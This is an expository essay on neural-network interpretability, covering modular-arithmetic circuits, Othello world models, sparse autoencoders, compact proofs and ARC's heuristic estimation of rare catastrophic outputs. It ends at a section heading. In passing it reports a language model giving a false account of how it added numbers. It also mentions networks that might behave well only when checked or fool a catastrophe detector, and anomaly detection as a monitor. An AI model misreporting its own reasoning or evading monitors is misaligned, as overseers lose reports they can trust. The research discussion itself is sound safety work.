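For 210°, the cosine is about −0.87 and the sine is −0.5. For 240°, the cosine is −0.5 and the sine is about −0.87. The first identity gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The point (0, 1) is at 90°, which is the correct angle for the sum.

Finally, the network gives every possible answer *c* a score of cos(*A* + *B* − *C*), where *C* is the angle for *c*. The right answer, 3, scores cos 0° = 1. But 2 and 4 are only 30° away and score 0.87, and with a modulus of 113 the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998. The network gets around this by using several circles with different steps and adding up the scores. Suppose we add a second circle on which each number is 150° further round than the last:

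| Possible answer to 7 + 8 | Score with 30° steps | Score with 150° steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The best wrong answer now scores half as much as the right one instead of 87 per cent as much. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five circles.

If this account is right, the activity the network relies on should lie along ten directions, one cosine and one sine for each circle. Nanda and colleagues tested this on the layer just before the output. Keeping only the activity along those directions halved the network's error. Removing that activity made the network do worse than if it had treated all 113 answers as equally likely. The rotation formula accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. A little remains unexplained, but the interventions are strong evidence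 that the account describes how the network works.

The account also lets researchers test whether a network has memorised its examples or found a rule, which a printed list of its operations does not. If the network has memorised them, removing the five circles' contribution to its output should barely change its answers on those examples. Nanda and colleagues repeated this test throughout training and found that the rotation mechanism formed gradually, between about the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass, while the network was still doing badly on new pairs. Its performance on new pairs improved suddenly afterwards, as it lost what it had memorised.

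Few people would add two numbers by working out their cosines, but anyone who knows some trigonometry can follow the method. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in a different kind of network, an image-generating diffusion model that had learned to add using images in place of numbers.

### The clock and the pizza

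Networks can learn modular addition without using the rotation method that Nanda and colleagues found. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call rotation the Clock algorithm and point out that it requires multiplying numbers that come from the two inputs. A transformer can do this with its attention mechanism, which controls how much information each position in the input passes to the others. When Zhong and colleagues trained a network with its attention held constant, it learned a different method, the Pizza algorithm.

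This method also places the two numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. With a modulus of 12, the midpoint of 7 and 8 is at 225°, just inside the circle. The midpoint of 5 and 10 is also at 225°, but closer to the centre, and the midpoint of 1 and 2 is on the opposite side, at 45°. All three pairs add up to 3 modulo 12, and their midpoints lie on one straight line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, and the points closest to each line form two opposite slices of the pizza. The network has to determine which pair of slices contains the midpoint. To treat opposite slices as the same, it needs absolute values, which it can compute with units that replace negative numbers with zero.

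The two algorithms give the same answers most of the time, but they differ in how strongly they favour them. On a single circle, the Clock gives every right answer a score of 1. In the Pizza algorithm, the score depends on how far the midpoint is from the centre:

| Sum | Right answer | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 8 | 3 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 5 + 10 | 3 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

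The third sum fails because 1 and 7 are on opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is the centre, which is on every line. A network can make up for this by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle may not be opposite on another. Zhong and colleagues worked with a modulus of 59, where no two numbers are exactly opposite but some come close. When they restricted the constant-attention network to one circle, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4 per cent.

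They also compared each algorithm's predicted scores with the network's actual scores on a single circle. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent. Someone who had considered only the Clock might have found 75 per cent encouraging, although the Clock was the wrong algorithm for this network.

Both algorithms are easy enough to teach, but many networks used neither. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged the numbers in clean circles, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers did. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of these for later study. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that networks that differ in such ways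 share a single abstract algorithm. If so, two networks could have the same mechanism when described coarsely and different mechanisms when described in more detail.

### "Mine" and "yours" in Othello

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of her own, she flips them to her colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a transformer that was trained on lists of moves and learned to produce legal next moves. To test whether it kept track of the board, the researchers trained probes to predict from its activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which multiply each activity value by a fixed weight and add up the results, did poorly. Non-linear probes, which are small neural networks, did much better.

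*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network simply recorded whether each disc belonged to the player about to move. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right 90.8 per cent of the time at the first layer and 99.5 per cent from the sixth layer on.

To see why a linear probe can find "mine" but not "black", let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be 1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's.

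| Turn | Owner of the disc | *m* | *t* | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Player about to move | 1 | 1 | Black |
| Black | Opponent | −1 | 1 | White |
| White | Player about to move | 1 | −1 | White |
| White | Opponent | −1 | −1 | Black |

Suppose the network's activity contains *m* and *t*. A linear probe for colour would need numbers *p*, *q* and *r* such that *pm* + *qt* + *r* is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The results for the two rows with black discs are *p* + *q* + *r* and −*p* − *q* + *r*, which add up to 2*r*, so *r* would have to be positive. The results for the two rows with white discs also add up to 2*r*, so *r* would have to be negative. Since *r* can't be both, no linear probe can separate the colours. A non-linear probe can multiply *m* by *t*, which gives 1 for every black disc and −1 for every white one.

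Representing discs as "mine" and "yours" is useful because the rules of Othello are the same for both players. A network that does this can use one set of rules, while a network that used colours might need two. The representation also affects what the network does. When the researchers changed the represented board by adding and subtracting the relevant directions, the network's predicted moves changed accordingly.

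The network's categories differed from the ones the researchers first tried, but anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between them. Human players also think about which discs are theirs, so the only unfamiliar part was that the network apparently didn't represent the board by colour, which is how most people would describe it to someone else.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello moves. All seven learned the layout of the board and represented it in very similar ways. Their accuracy reached up to 99 per cent in a test that did not rely on labelled examples. This is some evidence that the layout they learned comes from the game rather than from one network's design or the labels researchers chose.

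### How a language model adds

Large language models can also do arithmetic, although they aren't trained only for that. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, adds two numbers, by describing its activity in terms of features and tracing which features influenced which others. The model used two paths in parallel, one for the rough size of the total and one for its last digit.

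In the sum 36 + 59, for example, the first path might establish that the total is between 88 and 97. The second path needs only the last digits. A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a feature that becomes active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that favours answers ending in 5. The only number between 88 and 97 that ends in 5 is 95. This method never carries a one from the units to the tens, because the rough estimate already allows for it.

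When someone asks the model how it got the answer, however, it writes that it carried the one. This correctly explains why 36 + 59 is 95, and most readers will understand it at once, but it isn't how the model added the numbers. The model probably learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it. Its training rewarded it for predicting right answers, whatever method it used, and for predicting how people explain addition, which usually involves carrying. Nothing in that training would have required the explanation to match the method.

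A person can understand the real method about as easily as the one the model describes, and could use the real method to predict the model's mistakes. If the rough estimate were too high or too low, the total would probably be wrong by exactly ten, even for a sum with nothing to carry, such as 42 + 57. The model's written explanation is inaccurate, but it gives no reason to think that the internal method is hard to understand.

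### What a model can put into words

The model's account of its arithmetic might be false because the model cannot describe the steps it takes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) investigates which internal states a model can put into words, mostly using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Gurnee and colleagues' method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in the model's activity for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. They calculated how a slight change in the activity at one layer would affect the model's scores for that word, both immediately and later in the text, and averaged the effect over 1,000 texts. Averaging filters out states that might lead to the word in one text by accident, and leaves those that generally make the model more likely to produce it. The J-space is their name for the states that can be made by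 combining a small number of these directions.

When the model has to say how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens gives "spider" at the middle layers, although that word appears in neither the question nor the answer. After Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They made similar replacements on 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step, and the model gave the answer that fitted the replacement in 70 per cent of trials.

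But the model did not need the J-space for everything. In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French":

| Task | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
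| Say whether the passage switches language, when one sentence is in French | Yes | Yes |

The model evidently had a second representation of the language, outside the J-space, which it used to write Spanish and to notice a French sentence. Similarly, when the model continued a passage with lines of a certain length, it broke its own lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear there, and changing them changed the model's answer from 46 to 65. The model used the line length in both cases, but only put it in a form it could report when asked about it.

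According to Anthropic, speaking fluently, using correct grammar and recalling simple facts do not generally involve the J-space, which accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activity. Gurnee and colleagues found that the features outside the J-space were mostly to do with grammar and keeping track of the text, so it would be wrong to assume that the rest of the activity consists of alien concepts. Line length, for example, is a familiar quantity that the researchers could describe in ordinary words even when the model could not. People may therefore understand a state by other means when the model cannot report it.

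The same distinction may help to explain the false account of addition. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens gave 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. These are the results of the three steps, but they do not show how the model got each one. A model might be able to report its intermediate results correctly while the method that produced them stayed outside the J-space. Nobody has shown that this happened in the earlier model, and the experiments on numbers were among the less successful. Replacing one number word with another often failed to change the answer, perhaps because the model represents small numbers in some other way.

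The lens can show only concepts that have a single entry in the model's vocabulary, so a phrase such as "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It lists concepts but not how they are related, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" can appear together without any indication that spiders have eight legs. At some points, Gurnee and colleagues could not make sense of the listed words. Those words could be noise, concepts that have no one-word name, or something real that the researchers did not recognise. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so other people can check at least the basic method.

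### When the tool supplies the categories

Every direction the Jacobian lens finds comes with a word from the model's vocabulary. If a network had a concept with no name in any human language, the lens could at best return a strange mixture of words. Philosophers of science call an observation theory-laden when it depends on ideas the observer already had. Most tools for reading networks are theory-laden to some degree. A probe, for example, tests only for the concept a researcher has chosen.

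The wrong choice can make a simple mechanism look incomprehensible, as the Othello probes for "black" and "white" did. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes another example, in which earlier researchers applied the analysis that had worked for addition to networks that do modular multiplication. The analysis looks for patterns that repeat at regular intervals as a number increases in steps of one. It found a jumble of patterns at every interval, which suggested a much less intelligible algorithm.

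The jumble came from putting the numbers in the usual order. For multiplication, the natural order is by powers. Here are the powers of 3 with a modulus of 7:

| Power | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

To multiply 2 by 6 modulo 7, we can write them as 3² and 3³ and add the exponents to get 3⁵, which equals 5. Multiplying directly gives the same answer, since 12 − 7 = 5. The next power, 3⁶, equals 1, as 3⁰ does, so the powers repeat every six steps, like positions on a clock. A network that puts the numbers in this order can therefore multiply by rotation. The mechanism had looked foreign, but when the researcher's analysis used this order too, only a few patterns remained, and the algorithm was easy to recognize as the familiar one.

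### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers would like a tool that finds a network's features without being told what to look for. The most popular is the sparse autoencoder, which picks its few features from a long list. If *x* is the activity, a common version, which *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) sets out, computes

*z* = TopK(*W*<sub>enc</sub>(*x* − *b*)) and *x̂* = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*z* + *b*

The first step multiplies the activity by a table of weights to get a strength for each feature, then keeps the *k* largest strengths and sets the others to zero. The second step uses the remaining features to rebuild the activity. Training adjusts *W*<sub>enc</sub>, *W*<sub>dec</sub> and *b* to make the rebuilt activity *x̂* as close as possible to *x*. Researchers or a language model then look at the inputs that activate each feature most and write a description of the feature.

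This method does not require anyone to name a concept in advance, but it assumes that the activity is a sum of directions, with only a few active at a time, and researchers decide how many features to allow. Suppose that a network has two units with activity (3, 4), and that the list contains the directions (1, 0) for "round", (0, 1) for "red" and (0.6, 0.8) for "tomato". We can describe the activity exactly as 3 times "round" plus 4 times "red", or as 5 times "tomato", since 5 × 0.6 = 3 and 5 × 0.8 = 4. If *k* is 1, the autoencoder has to use "tomato", but this does not show that the rest of the network treats tomatoes as a single category, because it might use roundness and redness separately.

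The method also treats a feature as important if it helps to rebuild the network's activity, whether or not it affects the network's behaviour. In the experiments on the J-space, the part of a concept's representation inside the J-space carried 6 to 7 per cent of the variation. Swapping that part for the corresponding part of another concept brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5 per cent. An autoencoder could therefore rebuild 90 per cent of the activity and still miss the part that determined the answer.

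*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) gives a more direct reason for caution. Sparse autoencoders applied to transformers with random weights still found features that looked interpretable, and the usual automatic scores did not reliably distinguish these features from those of trained networks.

The likely cause is the input, as with the high similarity scores of untrained networks. Even a transformer with random weights responds differently to different words, so an autoencoder might find a feature that is active whenever the text contains "cat". A language model given examples of that text would describe the feature as "mentions of cats". The description would get a high score because the model could use it to predict when the feature would be active. Although the description would be true, the category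 would have come from the text.

The result concerns how well a description predicts when a feature is active. It leaves open whether the feature affects the model's output, so it does not show that the features in trained networks are illusions. Amplifying the Golden Gate Bridge feature in a trained model produces answers about the bridge, whereas a model with random weights gives no sensible answers to change. People who use sparse autoencoders can therefore reply that changing a feature should also change the model's answers in the way its description predicts. They can also compare their results with random baselines, which is the subject of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

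### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Testing a network's mechanism by intervention does not guarantee a single explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) applied the standards of mechanistic interpretability to very small networks and found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour that passed the same tests.

An invented network shows how this can happen. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and has to output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Its first unit adds the inputs. Its second unit adds them, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with zero. The network outputs the first unit's value minus twice the second's.

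| Inputs | First unit | Second unit | First minus second | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

One researcher might say that the network counts the ones and subtracts two if both inputs are 1. Another might say that it checks whether at least one input is 1, by taking the difference between the units, and then subtracts one if both are. Each account gives the right output in every row. Each also passes intervention tests, as long as the researcher changes one of her own variables and holds the other fixed. But the second researcher will say that the network has the category "at least one", while the first will say that the network doesn't need it.

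The disagreement in this example is mild because we can convert either account into the other, just as we can describe a pendulum by its angle and speed or by their sum and difference. Explanations can also differ about which parts of the network produce the behavior, or which algorithm those parts carry out. Those differences are harder to dismiss as two ways of saying the same thing.

Méloux and colleagues themselves consider the reply that an explanation may not have to be unique to be useful. An engineer can use any account that lets her predict and control a network, but that doesn't help someone who wants to know which categories the network uses. Williams and colleagues' view that the best way to divide up a network depends on the purpose goes further, because it implies that this question may have several correct answers. On their view, the counting account and the "at least one"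 account can both be correct, but two accounts that make different predictions about the same intervention cannot.

The other reply is that researchers should use stricter tests. Zhong and colleagues used one to distinguish the Clock and Pizza algorithms, which a test of accuracy could not separate because both give the right answers. Both algorithms also use circles. The Pizza algorithm begins by averaging the two numbers' points, so moving one point slightly should have the same effect as moving the other. In the Clock algorithm, the effects generally differ. Zhong and colleagues measured how similar the two effects were, with 100 per cent meaning identical directions. The similarity was 99 per cent for the network with constant attention and 33 per cent for the network with ordinary attention. For small networks, researchers can go further and try to prove that an account guarantees a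 certain level of performance.

Stricter tests can eliminate wrong explanations only if somebody has proposed them, so cases where no proposed explanation works are hard to interpret. About two-thirds of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer networks did not arrange numbers in clean circles. Some of them may use a method that people would struggle to follow, or they may use a simple one that would become obvious if the numbers were in a different order, as happened with multiplication. These networks are weak evidence against explanatory optimism until researchers have tried more ways of describing them.

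## Formal explanations of networks that need no human reader

Researchers explained the adding networks and the Othello network by recognising what each was doing. An explanation could instead be a mathematical object, such as a proof or a list of correlations between the network's parts, from which a computer derives facts about the network's behaviour. We would judge the explanation by what the computer can derive from it and how much computation that takes, whether or not anyone finds it clear. If this works, people could use accurate explanations even for networks full of alien concepts.

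### Shorter proofs of a network's accuracy

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They then looked for ways to prove each network's accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists. The brute-force proof runs the network on every list and counts the right answers. It gives the exact accuracy, 99.92 per cent on average, but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. Each extra number in the list would multiply the cases by 64, and four was the most the researchers could manage.

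To find shorter proofs, the researchers first worked out the mechanism. These networks copy the numbers they attend to, and each increase of one in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. In the list 10, 7, 12, 11, the 12 would get about 73 per cent of the attention, the 11 about 21 per cent, the 10 about 6 per cent and the 7 almost none, so the copied 12 outweighs the others.

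The "cubic" proof uses the way these contributions add up. For the list 5, 9, 40, 12, if we ignore the order of the numbers and the scaling of attention, the network's margin in favour of 40 is the average of its margins on two simpler lists, 5, 5, 40, 12 and 9, 9, 40, 12, so a network that gets both of those right must also get the original right. The proof therefore needs to examine only lists made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other value. This reduces the number of cases from the order of 64⁴ to the order of 64³.

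"Sub-cubic" proofs go further by treating all the numbers well below the largest as a group and assuming that the list contains the most harmful of them. They can do this because small numbers get little attention.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | about 2 million | 70.2% |
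| Sub-cubic, with a cruder treatment of sums | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee gets weaker because a short proof has to assume the worst case for whatever it doesn't check. Suppose a network is right whenever two contributions add up to more than zero. In one case they are 5 and −3, and in another −3 and 5, so the total is 2 both times. A proof that saves time by taking the lowest value of each contribution separately gets −3 − 3 = −6, and has to count the network as wrong in both cases.

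A mistaken interpretation cannot produce a false guarantee, because the researchers prove for each strategy that the computed figure never exceeds the true accuracy of any network with this design. A strategy based on a misunderstanding of the mechanism would give a low figure, perhaps zero, but still a correct lower bound.

### What the shorter proofs measure

Gross and colleagues found that proofs that used more knowledge of the mechanism tended to be shorter. They estimated how many free quantities it would still take to describe the network's behaviour, given a proof's assumptions. The estimate was about a billion for the brute-force proof, 16,000 for the cubic proof and 8,000 for the basic sub-cubic one. The connection is not very surprising, since they had used their knowledge to shorten the proofs.

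Comparing proofs of the same length is more informative. Some strategies assumed that a number's size alone determines how much attention it gets, and they tended to give better guarantees for those of the 151 networks where this was closer to the truth. The relationship was loose, accounting for only about 41 per cent of the variation even in the strategy where it was clearest. Still, it suggests that guarantees can be used to grade how faithful an explanation is without anyone judging whether it is convincing. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading causal explanations found by any other method, because explanations that are both accurate and simple produce better proofs.

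This grade does not measure how well a person understands the network. Insight into the network made the proofs shorter because people could use the regularities they found in the weights, but a proof can use any regularity, even one that nobody has a concept for. A computer that searched for short proofs might find some that no person could follow. Even in this small case, Gross and colleagues report that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights, though they did confirm some details, for example that one path through the network hardly depends on the last number in the list.

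The method also has trouble with small errors. The attention scores come from multiplying several tables of weights. When the researchers simplified the product, the error was small. Simplifying each table separately would have taken less computation, but they then had to allow for the worst way the errors could combine. That allowance was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why such errors mostly don't build up. If so, worst-case proofs will get harder in larger networks, and they suggest estimating what typically happens instead.

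### The presumption of independence

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has worked on such estimates for several years. Its starting point is *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022). The presumption is that if you know how likely two events are, but nothing about how they are related, you multiply their probabilities to estimate the chance of both, then revise the estimate if someone points out a connection.

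An example is estimating how often *x* and *x* + 2 are both prime when *x* is near a million. About one number in 13.8 is prime there, so the first estimate is 1/13.8², or one in 191. But if *x* is prime, it is odd, so *x* + 2 is also odd and therefore twice as likely to be prime as a number picked at random. This raises the estimate to one in 95.

Correcting for division by 3, by contrast, lowers the estimate. A large prime leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and if the remainder is 1, then *x* + 2 is a multiple of 3. So *x* + 2 has a one-in-two chance of not being a multiple of 3, compared with two in three for a random number. Multiplying the estimate by ¾ to account for this gives one in 127. The corrections for 5, 7 and all larger primes bring it to about one in 145.

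No one has proved that this density is right, and a new correlation could overturn it. The same first step gives a density of one in 191 for *x* and *x* + 1 both being prime, but one of them is always even, so this never happens at this size.

A circuit or network also computes its output from intermediate quantities that may be correlated. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a small circuit outputs 1 when exactly one of two earlier gates outputs 1. If each gate outputs 1 with probability 3/8, independently of the other, the circuit outputs 1 with probability 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8, or about 47 per cent. But the gates share an input, so they agree more often than independent gates. They differ for only two of the circuit's eight possible inputs, so the true figure is 25 per cent. A heuristic explanation of the circuit would include this correlation.

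Christiano and colleagues used the term heuristic estimator for a program that takes a quantity and a set of such arguments and always returns a best guess, whereas a proof checker needs a complete proof before it can return a verdict. They listed six properties that a good estimator should have, for example that its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the terms, but they knew of no estimator that had all six. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, because it should already have corrected any error it could predict, for example by adding 3 to an estimate that was 3 too low.

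Even a valid argument can make an estimate worse. Suppose three unknown numbers are each 1 or −1, so that the best guess for their total is 0. If someone proves that the first is 1, the guess rises to 1. But if the other two are −1, the true total is −1, and the guess has moved away from it. Christiano and colleagues accept that someone who chose arguments to mislead would usually succeed. This matters more if no person will read the arguments.

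### Why ARC does not require people to understand

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate how often a network would do something catastrophic, even if this is too rare to show up in tests. Its paper *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple case. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If an explanation shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, whereas observing a catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸.

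A person can understand this explanation, but ARC expects the structures in real networks to be far too complex for people to understand. It imagines explanations in a formal language that may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. A computer would process them, and people would use only the resulting estimates. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want people to understand the explanations, so alien concepts are a bigger problem for their project than for ARC's.

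Averaging a network's outputs on *N* random inputs gives an estimate of its mean output, with an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by *N*. ARC's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that an estimator given a suitable explanation, no larger than roughly the size of the network, can be at least as accurate in about the same computing time without relying on samples. To stop an explanation from simply stating the answer, ARC requires the estimator to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network.

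The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls such an estimator mechanistic, although it has no formal definition of the word. The rough rule, set out in ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose a program takes one of 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible inputs, and the only available explanation suggests that its average output is 0. The estimator checks 100 inputs and gets 1 each time. Sampling would suggest an average of 1, but a mechanistic estimator should return 100/2<sup>*n*</sup>, because no explanation yet connects those inputs with the rest. This caution makes sense if training might have produced a network that behaves well only when someone is checking.

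Heuristic explanations protect less against mistakes than compact proofs do. An estimator that relies on a false claim about a network may give a badly wrong answer, and the Alignment Research Center does not require the estimator to verify the claims. The center hopes instead to build the explanation alongside the network, recording structure as training creates it, and to prove that this procedure gives accurate estimates on average. People would then have to understand and trust the procedure, but would not have to understand the explanations it produced.

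### Results with random networks

In 2025 ARC reported methods that matched sampling on several mathematical problems, such as estimating how much space remains after randomly placed planes each cut away one side. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues published the main result for networks in May 2026, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a plain network in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. For MLPs with random weights, the paper estimates the average output over inputs drawn from a bell curve.

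The method tracks how activity is distributed at each layer instead of running examples through the network. Suppose a unit's total input follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the unit replaces negative totals with zero. A formula then gives its average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, without any samples. The method also tracks how the units vary together and, in versions that need more computation, how far the distributions depart from a bell curve. It uses these quantities to calculate the same quantities for the next layer.

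For networks with 256 units per layer, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed version began to do worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations but leave out the extra steps that currently take up most of the programs' running time.

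The results on rare events are closer to ARC's purpose. Wu and colleagues estimated how often a unit's total would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as drawing 5,700 samples. With that much computation, sampling is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than one in 5,700. The new method had an error below 30 per cent for events with a probability of about one in 570,000, and it still beat the alternatives for events nearly 100 times rarer.

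This shows that a computer can predict some of a network's behaviour from its weights alone, without a person interpreting any part of it. But a network with random weights has no learned structure to explain, and ARC notes that the explanation in this case might as well be empty. The result is good evidence that the estimator works, but it is hardly any evidence that useful formal explanations of trained networks exist or that anyone could find them.

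Trained networks remain the main obstacle. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described substantial progress on networks with two layers of weights, only the second of which was trained, but it had not solved the problem. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters that researchers have yet to interpret. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC does not fully understand how to identify structure and use it in an estimate in even one non-trivial case, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". ARC has also spent little time on real data, where no formula describes the inputs.

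In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, says it is very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but he thinks finding these explanations is more likely than not to be much harder than training the network. He says he can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated maths problems, but cannot predict the rate by analysing how the model works. He puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 per cent.

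### Whether accuracy is enough

If ARC succeeds, its explanations may be worth having even if nobody understands them. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes epistemic rigour, which establishes scientific understanding, from operational rigour, which makes systems perform reliably. Several philosophers have argued that reliable performance is often all people need.

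Maya Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), argues that people usually want an interpretable system for the sake of some other goal, such as justified beliefs or freedom from discrimination. She thinks they should pursue that goal directly, because interpretability is only one possible means to it. For example, an auditor who suspects a hiring program of discrimination can examine its training data and compare its decisions about different groups, and may find the problem without learning how the program works inside.

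In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek give a general account of when such trust is justified. Their view, called computational reliabilism, is that a researcher can be justified in believing a computer's results if a reliable process produced them, even if nobody can follow the process. Evidence of reliability can come from tests against known results, checks that the program's answers survive small changes in its assumptions, its record of successes and failures, and expert judgement. Durán and Karin Jongsma extended the argument to medical AI in 2021, adding that a reliable result does not by itself justify a doctor in acting on it, because ethical questions remain.

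These arguments seem right as far as they go, since people trusted aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked. But a record of success covers only the conditions in which it was collected. A classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture can have an excellent record and still misclassify a wolf on grass. An ordinary record also provides little evidence about failures that happen once in a billion uses. A formal explanation could help estimate how often such failures happen. A reliabilist would have no reason to object that nobody had read the explanation, but would ask how often estimates based on such explanations had turned out to be right.

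In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Emily Sullivan asks instead what people can learn about the world from a network. She argues that the main obstacle is a lack of evidence connecting the model with the thing it models, which she calls link uncertainty, rather than the network's complexity. Doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so a network that classifies photographs of moles can add to their understanding. A network that supposedly detects sexual orientation from photographs of faces is equally opaque but has much weaker support, because it might be responding to grooming or to the way people pose.

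If Sullivan is right, a formal explanation of a network would not be enough for someone who wants to understand nature. A proof that a network agrees with doctors' labels on 95 per cent of scans would give no evidence that the labels are correct, or that the pattern the network uses has anything to do with how the disease develops. Researchers would need experiments on patients or tissue for that, which they could hardly design without some idea of what the pattern was.

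This objection applies less to ARC's aims because ARC wants to predict what networks do. But the link between its estimates and real catastrophes could also fail. The computer would estimate how often a second program, the catastrophe detector, classifies an output as catastrophic, and ARC acknowledges that a sufficiently capable network might fool the detector. In that case, even an exact estimate of the detector's classifications could be wrong about how often catastrophic outputs occur.

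### Questions nobody asks

Someone who understands a mechanism can also notice problems she wasn't looking for. The cubic proof guarantees that the networks trained by Gross and colleagues are right on about 95 per cent of lists of four numbers. That figure gives her no reason to think about longer lists, but if she knows that adding one to a number multiplies its attention by 3.4, she might wonder whether the same mechanism could handle them. In a list of one 12 and ten 11s, the 12 would get only about a quarter of the attention, and the network would probably answer 11.

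A computer with a good formal explanation might correctly answer the question about longer lists if someone asked it. But a person who has to run an estimator for every answer is in much the same position as someone who has to run the network, and she has little to help her choose what to ask.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) requires an estimator to do well on randomly chosen questions. This only partly solves the problem, because it makes it harder for an explanation to work for one question alone, but random choice may almost never produce the question that matters. ARC's more ambitious proposal is mechanistic anomaly detection, in which a computer would use the explanation of a network's normal good performance to flag any case where the network did well for a different reason. For example, it might flag a scan that the network classified correctly because of a hospital's stamp in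 the corner, even if nobody had thought of stamps beforehand. According to ARC's 2026 overview, no one has yet turned this idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, and work on it is mostly on hold.

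## Machine-checked proofs that people cannot yet follow

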